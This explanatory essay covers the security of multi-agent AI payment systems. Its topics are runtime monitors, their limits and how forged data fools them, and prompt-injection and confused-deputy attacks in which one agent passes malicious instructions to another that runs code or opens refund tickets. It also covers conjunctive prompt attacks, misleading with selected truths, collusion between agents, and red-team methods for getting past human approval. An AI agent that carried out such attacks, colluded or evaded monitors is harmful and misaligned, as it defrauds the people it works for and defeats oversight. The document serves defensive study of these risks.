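Another test used nine language models as monitors. A scheduling assistant was allowed to reveal when someone was free but not why they were busy. It leaked the reason by offering one free slot if the person had an ordinary meeting and a different one if they had a confidential interview. When the models checked one run step by step, eight never blocked the assistant in 30 trials. Kimi-K2.6 blocked it in three, about as rarely as it blocked a harmless version. When the models could compare both runs, eight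 flagged the leak every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it 17 times.

A language model's answers vary by chance, however, so two different offers do not prove that a secret caused the difference. An auditor needs many runs, and even then gets only statistical evidence. Pandey and colleagues found no leak in 80 scheduling trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that result is still consistent with a leak rate of up to 3.7%. Their first analysis had reported a leak because the software mistook a chance difference in wording for one.

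Blocking such leaks as they happen is harder than finding them later. Coenen and colleagues give a method for enforcing many hyperproperties when a fixed number of runs take place side by side. They prove that no algorithm can solve the problem in general when runs come one after another, as the company's negotiations do. According to *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025), a monitor can never reach a verdict on some hyperproperties, because a later run might always supply the missing evidence.

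### Five rules for the payment agents

| Rule | Kind of rule | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above $10,000 without three signatures | Safety property | Enforce it |
| Every valid invoice is eventually paid | Liveness property | Detect late payments, if it sets a deadline |
| No agent leaks the budget | Hyperproperty | Detect leaks afterwards, by comparing many runs |
| The agents do not collude | Hyperproperty, in part | Detect some signs afterwards, then judge them |
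| Each signature reflects an honest reading | Not a rule about visible actions | Only judge it |

The payment program can enforce the signature rule because it controls the money. An agent could still get around the rule by splitting a $30,000 invoice into four payments of $7,500, so the rule should cover the total paid to each recipient. The revised rule is also a safety property, but to enforce it the monitor has to keep a record of earlier payments.

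Memory of this kind made a large difference in another of Pandey and colleagues' tests, where an agent was allowed to disclose only a limited amount of calendar information. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs without a monitor, in 20 with a monitor that compared each action with the agent's purpose, and in none with a monitor that tracked the total. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the most practical monitors for AI agents give guarantees for only one or a few steps ahead. Newer systems such as *VIGIL* (2026) check rules about the order of actions over a whole run, but they are still subject to Schneider's limit.

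With a 30-day deadline, the company can detect a late payment on day 31. A monitor could instead pay overdue invoices itself, but paying an invoice above $10,000 that two agents had refused would break the signature rule. "Valid" also still lacks a precise definition.

Collusion is hard to define in terms of actions. Two agents that approve the same false invoices may have made a deal, or they may share a model that misreads a certain layout, and the record looks the same in both cases. A more precise rule is that no agent's verdict may depend on messages from another agent. This is a form of noninterference applied to verdicts instead of price offers.

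The company can block messages between the agents on the channels it controls. It can also compare the verdicts they reach with and without communicating. If communication changes the verdicts, someone still has to judge whether the agents colluded or one of them pointed out a real error. The comparison would also miss agents that favour the same contractor without exchanging a message, because they run on the same model and reason alike.

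The last rule concerns what happens inside an agent, and a signature does not show whether the agent read the invoice carefully or obeyed an instruction hidden in it. The company can slip in false invoices and count how many each agent signs. This would expose a careless agent, but probably not one that is dishonest only about a particular contractor. The company can also have another AI model judge the agent's reasoning, but that model will miss some bad signatures and reject some good ones.

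### Stricter rules and what they block

An unenforceable rule often has a stricter, enforceable substitute. Schneider observes that a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original. Schneider's running example is a ban on sending any message after reading a certain file. If the file holds the budget, an agent that has read it cannot put the budget into a later message, even in disguise. But the negotiating agent also cannot make an offer once it knows how much it can spend.

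Tracking where data goes makes such rules less restrictive. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) runs each of an agent's commands in a disposable copy of the file system and records what the command reads, writes and tries to send. A file that receives data from a secret file becomes secret too. The monitor can therefore allow an agent to upload a report, then refuse the same command after the agent has copied secret data into the report.

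On two sets of recorded coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. This scope excludes attacks through systems that Tether cannot trace in detail, such as databases, and attacks that are harmful only because of what the text means. Sistla and colleagues write that no formal monitor can prevent the second kind without making the agent less useful.

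False alarms can be much more common for payments, because a fraudulent transfer and a genuine one use the same action. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recordings of GPT-4o doing banking tasks through a monitor. A rule that in practice flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks, but also flagged 44% of harmless runs. A narrower rule, which flagged only transfers to recipients that had not appeared in earlier account data, caught 70% of the attacks and flagged 24% of the harmless runs.

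At these rates, in a company with 10,000 invoices a year, 20 of them fraudulent, the broad rule would hold up about 4,390 genuine payments and catch 16 frauds. The narrow rule would hold up about 2,400 and catch 14. The real numbers could be very different, since there were only 25 harmless banking runs. The recordings also contained no approvals, so the monitor could not use authorisation as a reason to let a transfer through.

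The narrower rule also lets an attacker get past the monitor by forging account data. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like account data, and the monitor then accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the banking runs it had flagged. The attack stopped working when the monitor trusted only replies to lookups that the agent itself had made. This change did not reduce detection or add false alarms.

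Enforcing rules about meaning can disrupt an agent's work even more. Ray reran an agent 949 times with a small language model judging each action. Successful attacks fell from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs, but the judge blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. Blocking also changed what the agent tried next. In a separate comparison, the judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another five succeeded only when it was present.

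Redesigning the task is sometimes easier than monitoring it. Pandey and colleagues suggest producing each message from only the information the agent may reveal. The company could give its negotiating agent a price limit for each job, set without reference to the total budget. The agent then could not leak the budget, though it might miss a deal the budget would have allowed.

A monitor can require an agent to open the delivery record before it signs, but this does not ensure honest reading, because the agent can open the record and ignore it. The only rule about visible actions that is sure to prevent every dishonest signature is one that forbids agents to sign at all.

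## Harm by agents that follow the protocol

A group of agents can do harm even when every message has the right format, carries a valid signature and comes from an agent with permission to send it. Ordinary computer services can also produce bad results while following their rules, but AI agents do so in more ways because of how they read messages.

Suppose an ordinary payment service receives an invoice with the words "pay this one first" in its description field. The service only stores the words, because its programmers decided in advance which fields can trigger an action. An agent built on a language model receives the invoice, its own instructions and other agents' messages as one stream of text. It has to judge from the wording and context which parts to obey, so it may well pay that invoice first. Planting instructions in text that a model will read is called prompt injection, and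 a valid signature does not prevent it.

Better models have not solved prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes attacks by a group of AI agents that shared notes while searching for wording that worked. The attacks succeeded against even the most robust models. More capable models also worked together better as attackers, so progress in AI helps attackers as well as defenders.

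### Instructions that honest agents pass on

When several agents work together, one can read malicious text and another can do the damage. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested systems built with three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. The attacker controlled a file or web page that the user's agents would read, but none of the agents.

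In the simplest version, an orchestrator told a file-reading agent to open a file. The attacker had put a fake error message in the file, claiming that it would open only if run as a program. The file-reading agent reported this to the orchestrator, which told another agent to run the file, and the attacker gained control of the user's computer.

In tests, malicious web pages got multi-agent systems to run harmful code between 45% and 64% of the time, averaged across models. With some combinations of model and orchestrator, the attack always worked. Earlier kinds of prompt injection almost never got the systems to run such code.

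Triedman and colleagues explain the difference with an old idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that an outsider tricks into using authority the outsider lacks. The file reader accurately reported what the file contained, but its report made a stranger's text look like a message from a trusted agent. Unlike the agents in Vaid's experiments, which copied each other's cheating, each of these agents was trying to do its normal job.

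One agent's refusal did not always stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file reader then wrote a harmful script, with a comment warning that nobody should run it, and the agent responsible for executing code ran it.

These results come from models of early 2025, and newer models resist some attacks better. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied text that tells agents to pass it on to others. Stronger Claude models tended to recognise such text as harmful, and a warning in an agent's instructions also helped somewhat. The warning works because text keeps spreading only if it clearly asks agents to spread it, and the warning describes such requests. But the fake error message did not ask anyone to spread it, so this warning would not cover it.

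Keeping outsiders' agents away is not enough either. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack that spreads between different users' assistants through files the users exchange, even though the assistants have separate memories and never communicate with each other.

### Delegated authority

An agent that receives a delegated task usually acts with its own permissions and has only the information in the message. Suppose a manager asks an assistant agent to find out why a contractor is complaining. The assistant can read email but cannot change the company's records. It finds an email about a new bank account and asks the records agent to "bring the contractor's details up to date". The records agent has permission to change account numbers, so it enters the new one. The contractor's next payment will now go to whoever wrote the email, although the manager only asked for an explanation.

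No agent passed on a permission it lacked, so a rule against doing that would not have blocked the change. The records agent used its own permission for a purpose the manager had not intended. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, describes the recurring failure as a loss of origin, purpose or scope along the chain of delegation.

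*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates an attack of this kind on a sample application from Amazon. In the application, a supervisor agent passes customers' questions about energy to three specialist agents. The attacker, an ordinary user of the chat window, asked the supervisor to forward a message word for word to the agent for solar panels. That agent could open a support ticket when it could not solve a problem with a customer's panels. It opened one containing the attacker's request for a refund of 20,000 and for 1,000 free credits.

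The customer was allowed to use the chat, the supervisor to forward messages, and the specialist to open tickets. Unit 42 found no flaw in Amazon's platform, and the attack failed when the platform's prompt-attack filter was turned on. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work against a well-configured system. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection for such systems.

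### Harmless pieces that combine

A filter that inspects messages one at a time can miss an attack split between them. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested this in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using a client agent that divides a user's request into parts and sends each part to a remote agent. The attack combined a key phrase in the request with a hidden template in one remote agent's instructions. Each piece was meant to look harmless, and the attack was meant to work only if the key phrase reached the agent with the template.

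Arif and colleagues tested the system with neither piece, each piece alone and both, using three small models and three ways of connecting the agents. With both pieces, the attack worked in an average of 23% to 33% of runs, depending on the model. After they optimised where to put the pieces and how strongly the key phrase attracted the compromised agent, the averages rose to 60–65%. Existing filters were much worse at detecting the optimised attacks than the original ones.

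According to the paper's text, the pieces almost never set off the behaviour alone, but in its results table the optimised template alone did so in 20% to 50% of runs in some set-ups. The "harmful behaviour" was only printing a marker word. A real attacker may also have no way to influence which agent receives the key phrase.

True messages can produce a false belief when the sender selects which ones to send. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a contractor has changed banks. It then reads three true messages: the contractor has moved to another city, its old bank has closed a branch, and several firms in the new city use a different bank. If the agent lets each message triple the odds, they rise from 1:9 to 27:9, making it 75% sure. This would be reasonable if it had come across the messages by chance. But a sender who searched a hundred true facts for three that suggested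 a change could probably have found them whether or not the contractor had changed banks, so they are almost no evidence that it had.

In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of selection. One agent drafted a misleading story using only true fragments from real rumour cases, a second chose the order of the fragments, and a third checked that they were true and that the story was convincing. Attacker-controlled accounts then posted the fragments separately. The victims were agents whose task was to read the posts and report what had happened.

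Across 14 families of models, the attack succeeded up to 74.4% of the time against proprietary models and 70.6% against models with downloadable weights. Reasoning models were easier to mislead than ordinary ones, perhaps because they do more to connect the fragments. Other agents then judged the victims' reports and were deceived more than 60% of the time. The attacker no longer had to act at that stage, because honest agents were spreading a conclusion they believed.

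### Collusion

Agents collude when they coordinate towards a goal that they hide from the people they work for. For the payment company, collusion would remove most of the benefit of having four agents. If each agent independently approves 1% of false invoices by mistake, three or more agents approve the same one about four times in a million false invoices. If two agents collude and always approve false invoices, a third approval requires only one mistake from the other two, which happens about once in 50 false invoices.

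Hu and colleagues built the agents in their experiment to collude, so the agents' success rates measure how much damage a colluding team can do, not how likely agents are to form one. There is some evidence that agents can form such teams. Hu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which simple learning programs kept up collusive strategies when they met repeatedly, and others in which language-model agents developed collusive behaviour in economic settings.

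Agents need even less encouragement to coordinate in weaker ways. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) had agents based on 13 models predict mathematical functions. Each agent's instructions mentioned a shared message board but did not tell it to use the board or to cooperate. Agents communicated anyway. Sharing observations about a mathematical task is not collusion, but a company that needs four independent verdicts should not expect its agents to ignore a shared channel just because nobody told them to use it.

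Researchers have also shown that agents can secretly coordinate through messages that look ordinary and obey the protocol. Yang and colleagues conclude that one cannot confirm from the content of messages that agents reached their views independently.

### Did the interaction cause the harm?

Yang and colleagues propose testing whether interaction between agents contributes to an attack's success by removing the interaction and comparing the results. Suppose an attack succeeds in 30% of runs against a team. If it also succeeds in 30% of runs against a single agent with the same tools, the weakness was already present in the single agent. If the single agent's rate is 10%, interaction made the problem worse, and if it is zero, the harm arose only when the agents interacted.

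| Role of the interaction | Result of removing it | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The harm is unchanged | Any one of the agents would approve the false invoice alone |
| Amplified | The harm is less likely or less serious | One agent's mistaken note persuades others to approve |
| Created by combination | The harm disappears | The assistant and the records agent together redirect a payment, which neither could do alone |
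| Inherently multi-agent | The comparison makes no sense | Two agents collude |

A single agent cannot collude, so to study collusion, researchers have to compare the group with the same group after changing one relation within it, for example by blocking one channel between two agents.

Few studies make these comparisons. The review audited 44 works that mainly evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 studied at least one harm that a single agent could also suffer, but only six of the 21 tested a single agent. Thirty-six works, including some of the same 21, studied harms with no single-agent counterpart, and 12 of the 36 varied the relation in question. Most published success rates therefore show that an attack works on a group without showing whether it depends on there being a group.

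The experiment with the key phrase and the template tested each piece separately, so its design can isolate the effect of combining them, and Yang and colleagues single it out for this reason. But in one set-up the template alone worked in about half the runs and both pieces together worked every time, which looks more like amplification by their review's own definitions.

The review groups attacks into eight recurring paths and finds little direct evidence on two of them. In one, other agents or shared records gradually steer an agent away from its goal. Many evaluations touch on this, but researchers cannot distinguish steering from an ordinary drop in performance unless they specify which goal the agent was supposed to keep. In the other, an attacker disrupts something all the agents depend on, such as a shared service or the monitoring system.

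Evidence is also limited on how to recover from an attack once it has affected agents' memories, files or permissions. The same is true of systems that strangers can join, even though A2A exists largely to let agents from different organisations work together. Membership was fixed from the start in 42 of the 44 evaluations, and in the other two a single administrator controlled the new agents.

Chu found a related gap after sorting 116 papers by the part of an agent system they concern and how long the attack takes. Six of the grid's 28 cells cover attacks involving coordination between agents, their wider ecosystem or their governance, where the attack builds up over several sessions, hides in a model's training or has no identifiable starting event. These cells contain only 9 of the 144 entries (6.3%). Chu considers these threats the most severe of all, but that is one person's judgement,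 and Chu also sorted the papers alone. Slow attacks are harder to test than fast ones, so the shortage of studies is only weak evidence that the danger is small.

### Failures without an attacker

Groups of agents also fail when nobody is trying to harm them. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 annotated records of agents at work in seven popular frameworks. Experts first studied 150 of the records and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the work. The annotators' agreement on how to classify failures was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

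*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures among agents that estimated probabilities, even though every agent did what its role required. In one, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another, agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared.

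Such records show what went wrong, but not always why. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that several causes can interact in one failure. It examined only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. If agents ignore each other as often in discussions that end in a right answer, a company that stops them from ignoring each other may gain little.

Microsoft's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025 and revised it in June 2026 after a year of work on deployed systems. The revision, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, adds seven categories. In one, session context contamination, information that enters early in a long task biases later steps, although no single step looks wrong. In another, inter-agent trust escalation, an agent falsely claims a role or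 permission and an orchestrator accepts the claim.

The red team succeeded most consistently at getting past human approval. Sometimes it wore people down with requests, and sometimes it led an agent through a series of small steps, none of which seemed to need review. Microsoft gives no figure for how often this happened, only the phrase "very high frequency", so readers can't compare it numerically with other failures.

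Some of these weaknesses can cause harm without an attacker. An honest mistake in an agent's first note can bias the rest of its work as much as a planted one. A manager who receives 60 legitimate requests from an agent in one morning will learn to click "allow" without reading them.

### A forged invoice that every agent reads correctly

Suppose the payment company's agents now check every account number against the register of known accounts. A fraudster breaks into a contractor's mailbox and, from the contractor's real address, sends notice of a new account. The records agent enters the account in the register. A week later the fraudster sends an invoice for a delivery that really took place. Each of the four payment agents checks it:

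- The order number belongs to an open order.
- The amount, €24,000, is the price in the order.
- The delivery record shows that the goods arrived.
- The account number matches the register.

The invoice is forged, and the contractor never sent it. All four agents read it correctly and sign it, and the payment program releases the money. No agent has broken a rule or acted on a hidden instruction.

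More agents would not have helped. Suppose that one in 5,000 invoices that pass all four checks is forged. An agent that reads correctly approves every such invoice, forged or genuine:

Pr(approve | forged, checks passed) = Pr(approve | genuine, checks passed) = 1

An approval therefore adds no evidence that the invoice is genuine beyond what the checks provide. The chance of forgery is still one in 5,000 after one, four or a hundred approvals.

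Under the review's test, whether interaction caused the harm depends on which interaction the investigator removes. One agent alone would also have approved the invoice, so the four-agent vote inherited this failure from the individual agents. But if the test covers the whole company, the result changes, because the invoice would have failed the account check if the records agent had not acted on the email.

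The company could have stopped the fraud by phoning the contractor on a number it had before the email arrived. The call would have provided information that none of the four agents had. Calling about every invoice would be expensive, but calling only when an account changes would probably cost very little.

### Would a richer protocol remove these harms?

The forged invoice exploited a gap in the protocol that a better design could close. If every record had carried its origin, the payment agents would have seen that the new account number came from an unconfirmed email. If the records agent had been allowed to change accounts only after a phone call, it could not have acted on the email. Combining records of origin with narrow permissions would also reduce several of the other harms.

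Delegation would probably benefit most. Some proposed schemes attach the user's original intent to a permission, so that the intent stays with the task as agents pass it on. Permission to read email in order to explain a complaint would then not cover changing a bank account. However, someone still has to turn the manager's words into a permission, and "sort out the contractor's problem" could cover almost anything. Yang and colleagues list preserving intent, scope and origin through paraphrase and summary as an open problem.

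That problem also limits the defence against hidden instructions. If a request to run a file carries a label showing that it began on a web page, ordinary code can refuse it without relying on a model's judgement. But agents constantly summarise documents from many sources. If 5% of a company's documents come from outsiders and an agent summarises 20 documents at random, there is a 64% chance that at least one came from an outsider. If the company treats every such summary as untrusted, most of its agents' work stops. If it drops the label, the attacker's text looks like a colleague's again.

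Pieces that are harmless on their own are harder to stop because each has a legitimate origin. Narrow permissions would limit what a compromised agent can do once the pieces are combined. Verified identities would make it harder for one attacker to pose as many people while posting true fragments. But an accurate label on each fragment would not reveal the facts that the victim needs and the attacker left out.

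Collusion would change less. The company could close channels between agents, and records of origin could show that two of them depend on the same supplier or source, but neither measure would show why two agents agreed, and no monitor can enforce a rule about motives. A protocol can also require agents to attach evidence to every estimate, though it cannot ensure that the evidence is good. This requirement might have helped the agents that trusted empty work from earlier stages.

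Narrower permissions also force agents to ask people for approval more often, and human approval was the safeguard that Microsoft's red team got past most consistently. Microsoft recommends saving the strictest approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could do widespread damage. It also recommends generating the description that people see from the action itself instead of from the agent's account of it. Both measures should help, but a manager who sees an accurate description of a €24,000 payment to a registered account still has no reason to refuse it.

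A more capable fraudster could break into the contractor's invoicing system instead of its mailbox. The invoice would then carry the contractor's own signature, and its record of origin would correctly name the contractor's system. If the fraudster had also used that system to register the new account and persuaded one of the contractor's employees to confirm it by phone, the company would still pay, even though the richer protocol had worked as designed.

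## Putting a bound on the risk that remains

A fraudster who controls a contractor's own invoicing system can get paid even when every safeguard works, so the payment company cannot eliminate its risk. It can still try to put a bound on the probability of harm or on the amount lost. To bound the probability, the company has to know how often harm occurs, whereas a cap on spending limits the loss whether attacks are common or rare.

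### Adding up the ways to fail

If one in 5,000 invoices that pass every check is forged, a company that pays 10,000 invoices a year will pay about two forged ones. Since some fraud is close to certain, it is more useful to bound the risk of a serious loss. Let H be the event that the company loses more than $300,000 to wrong payments within a year.

When H occurs, either at least one of the protocol's assumptions A₁ to Aₖ has failed, or all of them have held. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the union bound. Therefore

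Pr(H) ≤ Pr(not A₁) + … + Pr(not Aₖ) + Pr(H and all the assumptions hold)

With invented figures for the payment company, the sum might look like this:

| Term | Chance within a year |
|---|---|
| Two or more agents are faulty at once | 1.0% |
| Someone else signs with an agent's key | 0.6% |
| The payment program or its list of keys is wrong | 0.4% |
| H occurs although all the assumptions hold | 6.0% |
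| Upper bound on H | 8.0% |

The table omits the assumption that messages eventually arrive, because lost messages can only delay payments.

The fourth row, which covers forged invoices and similar frauds, makes up three-quarters of the total. Halving the first three figures would lower the bound to 7%, while halving the fourth would lower it to 5%. The company should therefore phone contractors about new bank accounts before it pays for more agents. A company that stored its keys carelessly could reach the opposite conclusion.

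The union bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. If the first three were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1.99%, almost the same as their sum of 2%. If one break-in caused all three, the chance could be as low as 1%. Dependence can therefore make the bound higher than the true risk but never lower, whereas assuming independence made the estimates for groups of agents far too low.

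The bound is also conservative because it counts every failed assumption as a harm. A system may keep working by luck after an assumption fails, but its proof gives no reason to expect that. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggest that designers should at least count failed assumptions this way. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, defines an assumption's coverage as the chance that it holds in the real system, and treats coverage as an upper limit on what a designer may claim.

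A weaker assumption has better coverage, but it may require more equipment, which can also fail. Powell compares computers assumed to fail only by crashing with computers that may fail in any way. Tolerating one fault takes two computers under the first assumption and four under the second. In the example, each computer fails once in five years on average and a mission lasts ten hours. At those rates, two or more of the four computers fail in about three of every ten million missions. The two-computer system is more reliable than the four-computer system only if fewer than about one in 1,750 individual computer failures is something other than a clean crash.

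The inequality still holds if an assumption is missing from the list, because harm from that assumption's failure is counted in the last term, the chance of harm while all the *listed* assumptions hold. But someone who has overlooked an assumption will probably estimate that term too low. A long list can also make the bound useless, since 100 assumptions that each have a 1% chance of failing bring it to 100%.

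### What a clean record shows

The figures in the table need evidence, and a record of payments without errors is the easiest kind to collect. Suppose each payment has the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of *N* correct payments in a row is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, finds the largest plausible *p* by setting this chance to 5%:

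(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

*N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*N*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 10,000 faultless payments, the 95% upper bound is 0.0003. If the true rate were higher than that, 10,000 payments in a row would be faultless less than 5% of the time. The record is still compatible with an average of three wrong payments in the next 10,000. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need three million faultless payments, which would take 300 years at 10,000 a year.

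The payments also have to be actually correct, not just free of complaints. If the company's audits catch only half of all wrong payments, the bound doubles to 0.0006. The system has to stay the same too. If a supplier updates its model every two months, the company makes about 1,700 payments with each version, so its bound for the current version never gets below about 0.0018.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result for an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate. After the program has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the observer should put the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and even odds of a billion hours would require first watching it run for a billion. An observer who starts with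 strong beliefs needs less testing, but those beliefs need evidence too. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours practically has to believe in that figure from the start.

A supplier's good record gives only limited confidence in its next product. If all *n* of its earlier products met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini give the expected chance that the next one will as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 10/11, or 91%, after nine successes.

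A common reliability target for aircraft is one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is impractical to verify by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate that testing a single computer until its first failure would take an expected 1,141,550 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

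Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough, because testing tends to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

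The company also can't get around the problem by multiplying its agents' separate error rates, because their mistakes overlap. Butler and Finelli give an example in which two programs fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Someone could test the programs for 100 years and would probably never see them fail together.

Payment systems may avoid the longest testing times. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing to the aircraft target would take 1.32 years instead of more than a million. If a payment agent needed ten seconds to check a simulated invoice, a thousand copies could check three million invoices in a little over eight hours. A clean result would support an error rate of at most one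 in a million.

But it would do so only for simulated invoices. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long tests possible, but warn that the main doubt is then about the test equipment and the answer key. If the simulation covers 99.9% of the invoices that the company really receives, the agents might fail on all the others, so the bound on their failure rate could not fall below about one in a thousand, however many simulated invoices they had checked.

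In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the lowest failure rate people can demonstrate depends on the system and their budget. They denied having set a general limit, though some engineers have concluded that nobody can demonstrate a rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Guidelines for the UK nuclear industry did set a limit, at least in the early 1990s. Plant designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add separate safety mechanisms.

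### An attacker who picks the moment

The 3/*N* rule assumes that future invoices will resemble the tested ones. Suppose one invoice layout in a million makes the agents approve anything. A test with 10,000 random invoices has a 1% chance of including it. A fraudster who discovers the layout by experimenting on a copy of the model will use it every time, and the agents will approve each invoice. An attacker can also wait for a convenient moment, such as a weekend or a change of staff. The union bound still holds, but past frequencies do not give the probabilities it needs, because the chance of an attack depends on what someone can gain from it.

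One response is to measure attackers' effort instead of time. A badly protected system may run for years without a breach because nobody has tried to break into it. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) propose measuring the effort a breach takes, including money, time and skill. This also covers bribes, whose chance of success depends on their size and hardly at all on how long the offer takes. To estimate the chance of a breach this year, an owner must still estimate how much effort attackers will spend in that time. Littlewood and colleagues leave that question aside, partly because this information is hard to obtain.

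Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, offers a way to do without the estimate. Schechter defines the cost to break a system as the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw in it. If breaking in costs more than a thief can steal, a thief who wants money never has a reason to attack. A system that costs $1,000 to break can therefore protect $100, unless the thief can use the same flaw for ten or more thefts.

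A company can estimate the minimum cost of breaking its system by offering a reward for every reported flaw and fixing each one until the reports stop. If the reward is $50,000, the cost is then probably at least that much, because anyone who could find a flaw for less had a reason to report it. This seems to be the best available way to account for attackers who choose their methods and timing, because people seeking the reward can choose theirs too.

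A group that expects to steal $292 million will not report a flaw for $50,000, and an attacker who wants revenge or political effect does not compare cost with profit. Rewards for reporting software flaws do not measure how much it would cost to deceive or bribe an employee.

The cost of an attack can also fall quickly. In October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues had AI agents search 2,849 recent blockchain contracts for flaws, attacking only simulated copies. Running GPT-5 on all of them cost $3,476 and found two contracts it could steal from. That is $1,738 per vulnerable contract, against average takings of $1,847, which leaves an average profit of $109. But over four generations of Claude models, the computation needed for a successful attack fell by 70%. If the whole cost fell by the same proportion, the average profit would be about $1,330.

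Models have become much better at attacking since then. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although it had built the network without a deliberate way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Even with only 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is above 78%. Before April, no model had completed even AISI's small, weakly defended network (AISI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). A reward that nobody claimed in early 2026 is therefore weak evidence about the cost of an attack in December.

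### Limiting the loss

Suppose the payment program releases at most $50,000 in any hour, and the company can stop it within six hours of the first wrong payment. The loss grows by at most $50,000 in each of those hours, so

loss ≤ rate × time to stop = $50,000 × 6 = $300,000

This bound holds for a stolen key, a shared bug or a broken signature scheme, no matter when the attack happens. It does not depend on any estimate of how likely these failures are.

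The bound depends on how the company sets the cap. If the cap resets on the hour, a thief who starts at 9:59 can take seven hourly allowances, or $350,000, in six hours. A limit on any 60 consecutive minutes prevents this. The six hours also have to include the time needed to notice the theft and reach someone who can stop the program. If a theft begins at six on Friday evening and nobody notices until eight on Monday morning, the bound is $3.1 million. A weekend cap of $4,000 an hour would reduce it to $248,000.

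An hourly cap of $50,000 blocks any genuine invoice above that amount, so the company needs another way to make large payments. It could hold each one for 24 hours and alert a manager. If the company always notices a theft within six hours, it loses nothing on these payments, because it can cancel them before the money leaves. The delay achieves little if the manager cannot tell a forged invoice from a real one.

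The thefts of April 2026 were too fast for people to stop. In the KelpDAO case, all the stolen tokens left in one transfer. According to Hypernative's *Valid Signatures, Invalid Outcomes* (2026), the bridge had no cap on single transfers or daily totals. The forged message claimed to move 116,500 tokens from a blockchain that held about 49. Comparing the two numbers would have stopped the theft, even if nobody knew that the verifier's data servers were compromised. Hypernative sells software that enforces such limits, but the comparison is simple enough to judge without relying on the company's opinion.

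Hypernative also describes an attack on another bridge, Hyperbridge, in which a forged proof let the attacker create a billion tokens when only 356,000 were in circulation. The new tokens were nominally worth $1.2 billion, but the attacker made only $237,000, probably because there was little money in the market to buy them. A company can create a similar limit on purpose. If it keeps only $400,000 in the account its payment program can reach, a thief with full control of the program can take no more than that unless someone refills the account.

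Dividing authority limits losses in the same way. If no agent can both edit the register of bank accounts and approve payments, an attacker who takes over one agent has only part of what a theft requires.

An automatic halt can react faster than a person. For example, the payment program could stop itself if payments to recently added accounts exceed $10,000 in a day. But a false alarm would also stop the company's genuine payments, and so could anyone able to trigger the halt. In December 2025, Ethereum's automatic safeguard cut off block builders that had nothing to do with the fault.

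Halting also has to be safe. When a payment program stops, suppliers wait for their money, but flight-control software cannot safely stop in mid-air. In slides on fault-tolerant systems, Kopetz (2004) calls for a "never-give-up" strategy, a plan made in advance for what the system does when its assumptions about faults fail.

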